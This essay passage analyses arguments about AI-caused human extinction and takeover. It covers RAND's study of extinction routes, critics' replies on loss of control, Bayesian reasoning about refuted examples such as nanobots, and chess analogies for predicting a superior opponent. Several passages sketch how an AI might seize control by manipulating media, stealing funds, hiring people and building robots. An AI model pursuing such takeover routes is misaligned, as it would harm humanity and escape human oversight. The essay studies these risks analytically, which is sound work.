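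The requirement of an objective is also open to dispute. Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophe doesn't require hostility or any intention to harm, and could come from organisational failure or competitive pressure. Its definition of catastrophe is broader and includes irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different stages. Hunting down the last survivors of a plague takes intent, but an AI that already ran the world's industry might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

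### How "very hard" became "unlikely"

Vermeer concluded that each scenario for killing everyone would be "immensely challenging to carry out", but that extinction was still possible. Vermeer wrote that it was "not absurd" to think AI could cause it.

The second half was not conveyed as well. According to the subtitle of the Scientific American article, a little maths shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy". ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* went further, stating in its headline that AI "probably won't kill us all" and calling that outcome "highly unlikely" in its first paragraph. Vermeer's article contains no such estimate. He had been sceptical of putting probabilities on extinction, including forecasts of 0 to 10% by 2100. ConsumerAffairs also ranked pandemics as the most plausible threat, although the team had used the phrase "true extinction threat" only for the heat-trapping gases.

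Difficulty depends on who is trying, so a very hard task isn't necessarily unlikely to be done. Readers can reasonably infer that it's unlikely if they believe no AI will ever be much more capable than people, but not if they expect superintelligence.

Vermeer also argued that AI development shouldn't be halted, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The scenarios address whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether development should continue. A reader could accept every one of them and still think the benefits too small to justify the risk.

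A year later, the same report, written by sceptics, became a source of examples for the people they doubted. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over its approach to safety, wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article, still described some, and took much of the detail on nuclear war and bioweapons from RAND. Naming real weapons didn't win over every expert. The article quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissing the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi".

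### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning nonprofit, replied to RAND's report a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND's team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. In its view, the team had tried to predict what something vastly smarter than themselves would do.

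This is the unpredictable-opponent answer, and it works fairly well here because RAND chose threats that people already worry about, which is a poor way to find out what is physically possible. But the people giving the warnings had helped make pathogens one of those worries, so it is a bit unfair of them to complain when somebody examines that example.

The Observatory also argued that killing everyone is the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. Even a disease that kills 99.99% of people fails RAND's test for extinction. The Observatory's example was the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Killing roughly 0.01% of the population was enough to gain control. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people.

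The example supports the general point better than the number. By the time of the bombing, the German army had been fighting inside the country for four days, so the Dutch surrendered to an invasion as well as an air raid. Britain lost a several times larger share of its population in the Blitz and fought on. The occupation also lasted only five years, because other countries were still fighting, so it wouldn't count as a takeover in the sense of lasting control. An AI that had beaten every country at once would have no other countries left to fight, but that would be much harder than beating the Netherlands.

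Even so, the distinction between control and extinction seriously weakens any reassurance from RAND's findings. The team's constraints apply to an AI that goes straight from having no power to killing everyone, against people who are watching and resisting. An AI already in control wouldn't have to hide, could use human labour while it built robots, and could take as long as it liked. The Observatory concluded that the bar for loss of control, and so for eventual extinction, is far lower than RAND's.

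The argument from a stronger opponent is right about loss of control but concludes too quickly that extinction would follow. If conquerors seldom kill all their subjects, an AI might not either. Whether an AI killed everyone would depend on its goals. RAND had set those aside, and the Observatory praised RAND for concentrating on capabilities.

One commenter accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That objection is fair to RAND, which studied the risk named in the well-known statement by AI researchers that Vermeer quoted at the start of his article. The statement called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", and advocates who mean takeover would do better to use that word. The broader idea was available, since the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simple definition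 of an existential catastrophe as human extinction. RAND also dealt with loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), which recommends that developers prepare rapid ways to contain an AI.

### Does the critic owe an example?

Readers noticed that the Observatory's reply contained no worked scenario. One wrote that it "could have done with a concrete example". Another granted that nobody can reason like a superhuman mind, but argued that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and asked whether the natural first step was to name a strategy that would work.

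This demand is reasonable by RAND's own rules, because describing one scenario would refute the hypothesis. A defender of the reply answered that anyone who controls a population can do whatever they like to it, that past genocides needed little technology, and that an AI in control would have billions of years. This explains how an AI in control could cause extinction but not how it gained control, so the commenter's question still applies to that earlier step.

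The Observatory had sketched that earlier step. An AI might manipulate news and social media until people no longer wanted to resist, or steal from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed. The Observatory admitted that this was speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. That is true, but it weakens an argument meant to show that somebody else's numbers were wrong.

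The Observatory thought RAND had put too much weight on generally capable robots, since an AI could pay or persuade humans to help. That objection answers part of RAND's case, though according to The Sociable, the RAND team allowed for help from either humans or robots. Hired humans could help an AI begin an attack, but they couldn't maintain its computers after everyone had died, so the last stage still needs robots. One commenter thought RAND was probably wrong about how much more development those robots would take.

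Another commenter suggested that advocates ask sceptics roughly how many people an AI could kill at most. Anyone who gave a number above zero would already be thinking about mechanisms, and the advocate could then ask whether they could think of a better plan. The example would come from the sceptic, so the advocate wouldn't have to defend it. But a sceptic could reasonably answer "a few thousand" and stop there.

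### What such a study can establish

A study that examines one mechanism at a time can set an upper limit on the harm a single weapon could do, as RAND tried to do for nuclear war, if that limit depends on quantities that cleverness doesn't change. It can also identify a route that few people had worried about, as RAND did with heat-trapping gases, and show which steps of a scenario are weakest. For pathogens, the weakest steps were reaching isolated communities and keeping the AI running without people, so evidence that AI is getting better at biology should change the estimate less than evidence about robots.

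It can't show that no route exists, because the researchers don't know how many routes they have left out. It also can't easily produce a probability. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, emphasises that the whole subject is uncertain because the events in question are very rare or have never happened. He accepts that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach nearly everyone across a huge range of environments, but he thinks some possible catastrophes are large enough.

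Studying threats separately also hides how they interact. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks. RAND's remarks about combined methods partly address this, but an attacker who can combine methods has many more options than three.

The list of four capabilities is probably the most lasting part of the report, because it doesn't depend entirely on the three weapons. Any plan that kills every human, including one nobody has thought of, leaves an AI with no human maintainers. Someone arguing that an AI would do this can't avoid the problem by saying that the AI is unpredictable. They have to argue that it would have solved the problem first. Vermeer and Heitzenrater later took up general limits of this kind in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*.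 But the requirement applies only to extinction, because an AI that takes over and keeps people alive still has its maintainers.

Some risk modellers give the mechanism little attention. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sudden loss of control as a short chain in which a superintelligence builds weapons and humanity dies out. Most of the measures it recommends are meant to stop the chain from starting, by halting development at dangerous levels of capability. The paper notes that people who discuss this kind of risk tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios.

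### AI and biological risk in 2026

The pathogen example covers both the fear that a person will use AI to make a weapon and the fear that an AI will act for itself. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that arguments about weapons of mass destruction and arguments about superintelligence assume different capabilities. An AI could help a terrorist without being able to plan, hide or survive on its own, so evidence that it could help is only weak evidence that it could take over.

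Most of what official bodies and companies reported in 2026 was about people misusing AI. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The company acknowledged that such research can also lead to better vaccines, which makes these requests hard to judge. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that RAND published nine strategies in April for stopping people from using AI to create bioweapons, and that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems were incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

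*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 experts. One thought AI could let non-experts make existing biological weapons and help experts create new ones. Another was most worried about specialised biology models and considered their developers primarily responsible.

*How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) collects headlines from August and early September about AI creating viruses not found in nature and telling scientists how to make biological weapons. These reports make the design step in RAND's pathogen scenario look more plausible than it did in 2025, but they have no bearing on whether an AI could reach isolated communities or keep its machines running afterwards.

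In October a commission of the medical journal The Lancet listed 17 global threats to health and judged that two of them could cause extinction by 2100. Williams (2026), in *Humanity could become extinct by 2100*, describes these as a nuclear war severe enough to cause worldwide famine and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The commission considered both improbable, which Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) mentioned in its summary. Euronews' headline, *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026), left this out, and Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, called the end of the species "a distinct possibility". These headlines erred towards alarm, unlike those about RAND, which had been too reassuring.

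The commission and RAND roughly agree about pathogens, since neither would rule out that one could kill everyone. They disagree about nuclear war, which RAND expected some people to survive even if every warhead went off. Governments have studied the effects of nuclear weapons for most of the 80 years the weapons have existed, and experts still can't agree whether they could kill everyone.

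## If the example is refuted, how far should confidence in the whole case fall?

Learning that a much-discussed route to an AI takeover wouldn't work doesn't show that the danger was imaginary all along, as a critic may claim. It also doesn't justify an advocate in saying that nothing has changed because the route was only an example.

Refuting one route to takeover doesn't refute the claim that some route exists, but it can make that claim less likely. If someone thinks their lost keys are somewhere in the house and finds their coat pocket empty, the keys could still be in the house. But if they usually keep their keys in that pocket, it is now more likely that they left them at the office. An empty shoebox in the attic would hardly matter, because they didn't expect the keys to be there.

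### Chains and alternatives

Each route to AI takeover is a chain of steps, so Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario fails if any of its steps is impossible. Because the routes are alternatives, the failure of one doesn't rule out the others.

Ruling out one step in a chain lowers the chance of success much more than ruling out one of several independent routes. A chain of ten independent steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds about 35% of the time, and making one step impossible reduces that to zero. An AI with ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, has about a 65% chance that at least one works, and removing one route lowers that to about 61%.

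The case for expecting disaster contains both structures. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets it out as three linked claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible for people, and such systems would be able to take control of the future. The last claim holds if the AI either destroys humanity quickly or gradually gathers power and resources until it is in charge. It might destroy humanity quickly because it is extremely good at designing technology, or after first improving itself. Diamondoid bacteria are one example of this quick route, which is only one way the last claim could be true.

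Casting doubt on a claim the whole case depends on therefore weakens the case much more than ruling out one way an AI could take over. Suppose the three claims have probabilities of 50%, 50% and 80%, each given the ones before it, so the probability that all three are true is 20%. Halving the probability that the goals are bad halves that to 10%, no matter how many weapons an AI could invent.

Grace makes an objection of this kind to Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. He argued that a future designed without one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace compares this omission to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. AI systems that learn from photographs rarely produce faces without noses, so an AI that learned values from many examples might not leave out the dislike of boredom either. If Grace is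 right, the risk is lower for every route, including nanotechnology, pathogens and routes that nobody has thought of.

### The ship and the saboteur

The best debate about how much a failed route should count against the whole case is in the comments under titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). One reader wrote that an AI wouldn't need diamond, because highly engineered bacteria could do the job. Another commenter thought people should notice when an explanation changes like this, and told a story about a ship.

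In the commenter's analogy, Alice says that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, and repeats this ten times. Bob, an expert on steel and heat, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice replies that the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter granted that Alice could still be right, but thought listeners should lower their confidence at least somewhat, particularly if Alice had founded a group that warns people about the ship.

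Someone else replied that this got the original theory wrong, which was that a saboteur would sink the ship. People kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, and exploding the boilers was one possible answer, but it was never the reason for expecting sabotage.

A third participant turned the saboteur into MacGyver, the television hero who gets out of trouble by improvising with household objects, and rewrote point 2 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* to be about him. In this version, Bob's analysis makes an exploding boiler less likely but doesn't measurably change the probability that the ship sinks, because the boiler was just a concrete example.

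Alice's inventor then asked what would happen if the people who feared MacGyver jointly chose the ten clearest ways he could sink the ship, and all ten failed. Surely that should lower anyone's confidence, and if ten failures lower it, one should lower it by less. Strictly, this proves only that at least one of the ten failures should lower confidence, but there is no obvious reason to exclude the first.

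The reply about sabotage is right if people had reasons to suspect a saboteur that didn't depend on the boilers. If a guard saw a stranger climb aboard with a bag of tools, learning that the boilers are sound is only mildly reassuring. But if people suspected sabotage mainly because the boilers looked easy to blow up, learning that they are sound is very reassuring.

Yudkowsky's essay falls somewhere between these cases. It gives nanotechnology as an illustration, but it also describes the known lower bounds on nanotechnology as "sufficient to carry the point", and the rewritten version uses the same phrase about the boilers. Something can be sufficient to support a conclusion without being necessary, so the conclusion may still hold if the example is refuted. But it would then need other support, and point 2 offers little. A reader who already had other reasons to think a superintelligence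 would win should lose much less confidence than one who was convinced by the nanotechnology.

### The direct effect

Ruling out a route to takeover directly lowers the total risk by the amount that route contributed. Suppose someone puts the risk of takeover at 20% and thinks that 1 in 20 takeovers would happen through nanotechnology. That route contributes 1 percentage point, so ruling it out leaves 19%. If nanotechnology accounted for 19 in 20 takeovers instead, ruling it out would leave 1%.

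Even the small drop to 19% may be too big, because an AI that couldn't build nanomachines might use something else. Some of the lost percentage point then gets added to the probability of takeover by other routes.

Refuting the example should lower confidence even less for people who already doubted it. Kokotajlo, who gave a diamondoid nanofactory about 5% and some powerful nanofactory-like thing about 50%, could reject the diamondoid version entirely and keep nearly all of his view. An advocate who offers a route only as a lower-bound example may have attributed almost none of the risk to it.

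The direct effect can also change what kind of takeover seems likely. One commenter thought nanotechnology was essential to the story in which everyone dies without warning or visible preparation, because self-copying factories would let an AI expand its computing power without a global supply chain. Without them, it would have to obtain chips, power stations and robots in the ordinary way, which takes time and is hard to hide. In Grace's terms, some of the probability moves from quick destruction to a gradual gain of power. Even if the total stays at 20%, people would have a better chance to notice and respond, and different precautions would make sense.

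### The indirect effect

A failed example is also evidence about routes nobody has examined. Suppose either many workable routes to takeover exist, or few or none do. Someone who has no idea which is true gives each possibility a probability of 50%.

An advocate now offers their best example. If many routes exist, the example has a 50% chance of failing, because people make mistakes even when good options are available. If few or none exist, it has a 90% chance of failing. The probability that many routes exist and the example fails is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The probability that few or none exist and it fails is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. The example therefore fails 70% of the time, and when it does, the probability that many routes exist is 25/70, or about 36%.

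Each further independent failure multiplies the odds of "many routes" by five ninths. The probability falls to about 15% after three failures and about 0.3% after ten. Alice's inventor was right that the failure of ten hand-picked methods should change people's minds.

These numbers are only illustrative, and they concern the number of routes. The total risk falls by less, because an AI needs only one route. Suppose there is a 25% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence that turns against people, and that it is certain to win if many routes exist but has a 60% chance if few or none do. The total risk starts at 20%, falls to about 18.6% after one failed example, and is still about 15% after ten. If the 60% chance is lowered to 10%, the total risk starts at about 14% and falls below 3% after ten failed examples.

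Critics also rarely refute a route completely. Titotal argued that diamond nanofactories were decades away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all, which is a much weaker claim than that they are impossible. In the example above, the advocate's route already had a 70% chance of failing. If a critic raises that to 90%, the probability of "many routes" falls from 50% to about 40%, rather than to the 36% that a complete refutation would give. By the same reasoning, the carbon-placing experiments of 2026 should have made readers slightly more confident again.

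The least realistic assumption is that the ten failures would be independent. Ten plans might all depend on an automated laboratory that nobody has built. If the laboratory is impossible, all ten fail together, and their failures should not count as ten separate discoveries. But the same obstacle may also block plans nobody has proposed yet, so it could deserve more weight than one ordinary failure.

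How far confidence should fall depends on why the route fails. One simulated germanium tool failed to leave its carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but that has little bearing on pathogens, or even on other nanomachines. The argument that experiments would hold an AI to human speed applies to almost any new technology it might invent. RAND's point that an AI would need to keep running without human maintainers applies to every plan for extinction, though not to every plan for takeover.

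### Why some failures count for more

The size of the indirect effect depends on how much the example's chance of failing differs between the two situations. In the table, the probability of "many routes" always starts at 50%, the failure rates are invented, and the last column assumes the failures are independent.

| Kind of example | Chance of failing if many routes exist | Chance of failing if few or none exist | "Many routes" after one failure | After ten failures |
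|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest available | 20% | 90% | 18% | under 0.001% |
| The case worked out above | 50% | 90% | 36% | 0.3% |
| Chosen because it is vivid | 80% | 95% | 46% | 15% |
| A human guess at a far better searcher's plan | 90% | 95% | 49% | 37% |

A refuted example is real evidence that good routes to takeover are scarce if the advocate searched hard for the strongest one. It is much weaker evidence if the advocate picked a memorable story for a television audience, because such stories often have flaws even when the underlying claim is true.

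Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" is vivid, but he chose nanotechnology for the detailed analysis behind it. If an example was chosen for being well supported and the support turns out to be thin, confidence in the whole case should fall further than if the example had been chosen only for vividness.

Repetition can also make an example's failure more informative. If Alice mentions the boilers once, they may just be the first thing that came to mind, but if she mentions nothing else in ten conversations over several years, listeners can reasonably infer that she has no better example. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky denied his argument depended on nanotechnology that an AI could get right at the first attempt, yet used it in every example he gave when pressed. That is an exaggeration, since he also mentioned extreme persuasion after his TED talk. But he returned to nanotechnology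 often enough that problems with it should lower confidence in his case more than problems with a passing illustration would.

A refuted example also affects Yudkowsky's credibility. Someone who worked through the argument independently can ignore this, but someone who believed it because he seemed to know what he was talking about can't. Most people who hear a warning about AI are closer to the second person, though it would take experiments to find out how audiences react.

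It also matters whether the replacement was proposed before the original example was refuted. If Alice had mentioned the sandbar from the start, nobody could accuse her of inventing it to save her prediction. This partly defends Yudkowsky, whose TIME article named artificial life alongside molecular manufacturing in March 2023, six months before titotal's post, so the move from diamond to engineered organisms wasn't entirely new.

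An advocate who quickly replaces a refuted example with one that survives expert criticism has given evidence that there are many routes to takeover, but someone has to examine the replacement first. When the reader who proposed engineered bacteria was asked for details, they replied that explaining them would be an infohazard, meaning that the information itself could do harm. A sceptic then claimed to know a way to stop any engineered bacteria, and declined to reveal it for the same reason.

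The joke is fair, because an example nobody can check shouldn't change anyone's mind much. The concern about harm is also genuine, and it means that public examples may be weaker than the ones people keep to themselves. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy limits the public case and could leave the field to people inclined to believe it. They suggested showing the argument privately to sceptics with relevant expertise whom both sides trust. Outsiders could then at least learn whether the hidden example held up under their scrutiny.

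### Would a better searcher have found a way?

Advocates' best reason for discounting failed examples is that humans proposed them. A superintelligence would search far more widely, so the failure of human proposals may reveal little about what it could find. The last row of the table shows how weak such evidence can be.

Commenters on titotal's post tested this idea on nanotechnology. The head of a nanotechnology company said that the computing needed to simulate the necessary reactions accurately grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the electrons multiplies the work by 128. Faster approximations exist, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences an engineer needs to predict, and nobody knows which approximations to trust without testing them in a laboratory. The company head concluded that the technology would take years of laboratory work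 "whether it's done by a human or a thinking machine".

The main opponent in that exchange claimed only that these arguments failed to show a superintelligence couldn't do it, not that it definitely could. People have often taken a long time to solve problems that turned out to be solvable. A superintelligence might find patterns in existing data that humans had missed, or special cases in which the calculations are easier. It might also email a laboratory to ask for the measurement that would help most, though it would then be relying on an experiment after all.

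Another participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing power and effectively no useful experiments. The participant gave this team about a 40% chance of working out the technology, and supposed that a superintelligence would be more capable than the team. But the participant thought the question mattered little in practice, because weaker AIs would have made humanity obsolete before such a superintelligence existed.

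The opponent is right that decades of slow human progress are weak evidence of what a much better thinker could do. But the company head has a stronger argument about missing information. If existing data fit a wrong model of the chemistry as well as the correct one, thinking for longer won't help, and even a superintelligence has to run the experiment. The participants never settled the technical question of whether the data are that poor.

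An advocate who treats human failures as weak evidence, because people can't judge what a superintelligence could build, must also treat human successes, such as a design for a nanofactory, as weak evidence.

### When no failure is allowed to count

Advocates make the opposite mistake from hasty critics if they treat every working example as support and every broken one as a mere illustration. If a success would raise their confidence, a failure has to lower it, because the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the confidence they started with. In the calculation above, success has a 30% chance and would raise the probability of "many routes" to 83%, while failure has a 70% chance and would lower it to 36%. The weighted average is the original 50%.

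This applies to Yudkowsky's remark about AlphaFold 2. The program's success is reasonable evidence for his side, but anyone who counts it that way should also have been prepared to lose some confidence if every AI that tried protein folding had failed.

Alice's inventor made a similar point without the mathematics. They imagined a world in which people asked how MacGyver could sink the ship and were told only that examples were irrelevant, because his talent for improvising was enough. The inventor would be less worried in that world than in one with convincing examples. Losing an example brings us slightly closer to that world, so it should make people slightly less worried.

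The commenter who wouldn't update explained that they meant "measurably" literally. If their probability of disaster was 56.4% before reading Bob's analysis, it was 56.4% afterwards, because nobody can detect a change smaller than 0.1 points in their own beliefs. They then asked how large a change "somewhat" meant.

For their confidence to fall by less than 0.1 points from 56.4%, someone must think the boiler plan is at least 99.6% as likely to fail if MacGyver is going to sink the ship as if he isn't. That is plausible for a silly plan that nobody took seriously, but much less so for the plan that his most prominent accuser had described for years. Small drops also add up, so someone who rounds a 0.05-point drop to zero after each of a hundred failed examples ends up 5 points too confident.

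Defenders should also say what could count as evidence that a superintelligence couldn't do something, a question raised in the same comments. The company head's main opponent answered that people can confidently rule out an AI crashing the Moon into the Earth, because the physics doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. A similar argument might show that a machine the size of a cell can't store enough energy to build the parts it needs. Evidence of that kind would count against a whole family of routes to takeover, and an advocate who accepts it in principle has at least said what would change their mind.

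## Why can we predict that a stronger player wins without predicting its moves?

An advocate who has run out of examples, or chooses not to give any, has to argue from the opponent's ability alone. This requires an unusual kind of prediction, because people normally predict an outcome by predicting the steps that lead to it. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky approaches the problem by asking what a weak chess player believes when they believe that Kasparov is a strong one.

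Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing Mr. G, a grandmaster who isn't a contender for world champion. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their skill levels apart. If he had to guess either player's next move, he could only pick the move that looked best to him, so he would make the same guess for both in any given position.

His belief that Kasparov is better therefore shows only in his prediction of the result. He thinks a win for Kasparov is more likely than a draw or a win for Mr. G. "Kasparov wins" covers an enormous number of possible final positions, which is partly why it is easier to predict than a move. But a broad category isn't enough. If somebody randomly sorted all the final positions into three equal groups, nobody could predict which group a game would end in. People can predict a Kasparov win because Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

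### What the passenger has to know

Yudkowsky contrasts the drive to the airport, the essay's other example, with more familiar predictions. To forecast where the planets will be, an astronomer starts from where they are now and runs the model forward step by step. Some processes allow a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, we can tell it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each step. The shortcut works equally well for the 37th minute, but knowing the destination doesn't help the visitor predict the friend's choice at any particular junction. The visitor also doesn't need to know where the drive starts, because the car would still arrive at the airport if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

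The visitor does need to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan well enough to manage it, and knows the city. Yudkowsky describes knowledge of the city as a relation between the friend and the city. The visitor can believe that this relation holds without knowing any of the city's streets.

If any of these conditions is missing, the prediction fails. A skilled driver who wants the visitor to miss the flight will get them somewhere else just as reliably. A well-meaning friend who can't plan may set off too late, and an excellent driver who has never seen the city may get lost. Kasparov meets all three conditions in chess. In Go, he would still want to win and plan well, but we shouldn't expect him to beat a professional.

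Of the three, an AI's goal is the hardest to take for granted. Arbital argues that some predictions are possible without knowing the goal. If explorers found a giant alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could infer that its builders were very intelligent and that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. People might also infer a goal from past results. If a short description covers what an agent's past actions led to, it may describe what the agent wants, and the agent's future actions will probably lead to similar results.

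This kind of reasoning might let us predict that an AI would collect energy or computing power. To predict that it would defeat humanity, we also need a reason to expect it to be in conflict with people, whereas in chess the rules make the players opponents.

### Why nobody can predict every move

A weaker player can't foresee a stronger player's moves, because anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could make those moves and play at least as well as Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play.

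The programmers who built Deep Blue therefore had to give up foreseeing its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, because they had designed it to. Yampolskiy (2019) formalizes the principle that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. That wording leaves room for many individual predictions. For example, when a grandmaster loses a queen and can take the other side's queen in return, a beginner can usually predict the next move.

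One reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all of its calculations on paper. Strictly speaking this is true, but anyone who did it could also play as well as Deep Blue, as the principle requires, only extremely slowly. Modern chess programs examine millions of positions a second. A person who took one minute over each position and never slept would need nearly two years to examine one million. The reader also doubted that such speed should be called intelligence. That is a reasonable doubt about the word, but a person playing under a time limit still couldn't finish the calculations before having to move.

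Being unable to predict a player's moves doesn't show that the player is better than you, because the player may be choosing at random. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that a random opponent is as unpredictable as a brilliant one, and that you can be as confident of beating the random opponent as of losing to the brilliant one.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital turns this into a thought experiment. In every position of a game against Deep Blue, you write down a probability for each move it might make. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random using your probabilities, so it plays a move you gave 5% in 5% of cases. At every turn, you have the same expectations about either player's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

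If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than the best one you could find, so you should expect the game to go worse than you had thought. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad random pick, and you should expect to win sooner.

The moves of a chess game completely determine its result, yet two people can assign the same probabilities to the moves and different probabilities to the result. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose Deep Blue can sacrifice its queen, and you can't work out whether the sacrifice wins the game or just loses the queen. You think there is a 5% chance that it works. If it does, Deep Blue will play it 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, Deep Blue will play it by mistake one time in a thousand. The probability that Deep Blue sacrifices the queen is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 4.6%.

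If Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, the probability that the sacrifice works rises from 5% to 0.045/0.046, or about 98%. RandomBlue also sacrifices its queen 4.6% of the time, but it does so at random, regardless of whether the sacrifice works, so the probability stays at 5%.

This adds up over a whole game. If a similar decision came up on each of 40 turns, RandomBlue would have about a 17% chance of never throwing away its queen, and Deep Blue about a 96% chance.

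Deep Blue's choices depend on facts about the position that you don't know, while RandomBlue's depend only on your list. Those facts, such as whether the sacrifice works, follow from the rules and the position, unlike the cards in another player's hand. A reasoner who could work out every consequence of the rules would know them, and could also calculate Deep Blue's moves exactly. Their list would then contain a single move for each position, so RandomBlue would play just like Deep Blue. The puzzle exists because all people and machines have limited time to think.

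The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains this similarly. A smarter player knows more truths than you do about the vast set of possible games, and a surprising move from that player reveals one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they were surprised to find this isn't a standard idea in computer science. It may be more familiar in economics. A commenter on the 2008 essay suggested treating it as a problem of unequal information, like the one facing traders in thinly traded markets. If a better-informed buyer accepts a dealer's offer at once, the dealer has good reason to think the price was too low.

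Other commenters objected to an earlier version of the thought experiment, in which Yudkowsky himself assigned the probabilities of Kasparov's moves. He had said the randomised player would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov never would, such as opening by pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. The commenters replied that if he knew Kasparov would never make that move, he should have given it a probability of zero, so the randomised player would never make it either.

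The objectors were right about moves that even a weak player can recognise as dreadful. But a weak player can't recognise most bad moves, and has to give them some probability in case they are good. One of the objectors accepted that the objection doesn't apply to bad moves that a weak player can't recognise. The strength of the randomised player depends on how much chess the person writing the list of probabilities knows. Another commenter imagined Kasparov writing the list for himself, and expected the resulting player to be strong enough to turn Yudkowsky into "chunky salsa". At the other extreme, someone who knows only the rules could give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. Their forecasts would be well calibrated, because moves they rated at 5% would happen 5% of the time, but a player who followed them would be moving at random.

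The thought experiment also shows that a surprising move is bad news only if you already know that your opponent is strong, which limits the chess comparison. You gave Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same probability of making the move, so you can't tell from the move which of them you are playing.

### What the ratings predict

Chess players learn who is stronger from past results, which the Elo system turns into a rating for each player. Players gain points when they do better than their ratings predicted and lose points when they do worse. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen lost almost 20 points at one event in Budapest, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). In December 2026 he still led the world list with 2804, just 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura.

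The expected score of a player who is rated D points above their opponent is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

The expected score is the average number of points per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. When two players have the same rating, D is zero and each has an expected score of half a point. Every 400 rating points of difference multiplies the ratio between their expected scores by ten, so a player rated 400 points higher should score ten points for every one the opponent scores.

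The formula gives 0.517 for Carlsen and Caruana, which is hardly better than a coin toss. A contest between Carlsen and Stockfish would be one-sided. CCRL, a volunteer group that tests chess programs, rates Stockfish at about 3650 in games where each side has 15 minutes for 40 moves. That is 846 points above Carlsen.

| Stronger player | Weaker player | Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger |
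|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen (2804) | Caruana (2792) | 12 | 0.517 |
| Any player | Any player | 400 | 0.909 |
| Stockfish 14 (3549) | Carlsen a few years ago (2853) | 696 | 0.982 |
| Stockfish in late 2026 (3650) | Carlsen (2804) | 846 | 0.992 |

Stockfish's expected score of 0.982 counts each draw as half a win, so it could win fewer than 98.2% of its games. If Carlsen never won but drew 3.6% of the time, Stockfish would win 96.4% and have the same score.

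Predicting the moves is much harder than predicting the result. Someone who guesses each of Stockfish's moves correctly half the time has about a one in a trillion chance (0.5^40) of getting 40 in a row. Even someone who was right 95% of the time would manage it in only 13% of games. But someone who knows nothing about chess can calculate the likely result from the two players' ratings.

These figures are less precise than they look, because human and computer ratings come from different pools of players. Stockfish's developers explain that a match reveals only the difference between two players, so each pool needs a fixed reference point, and ratings from pools with different reference points can't be compared directly. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with rearranged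 starting positions. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *elo ratings in stockfish*, adds that computer ratings tend to exaggerate differences in strength by human standards.

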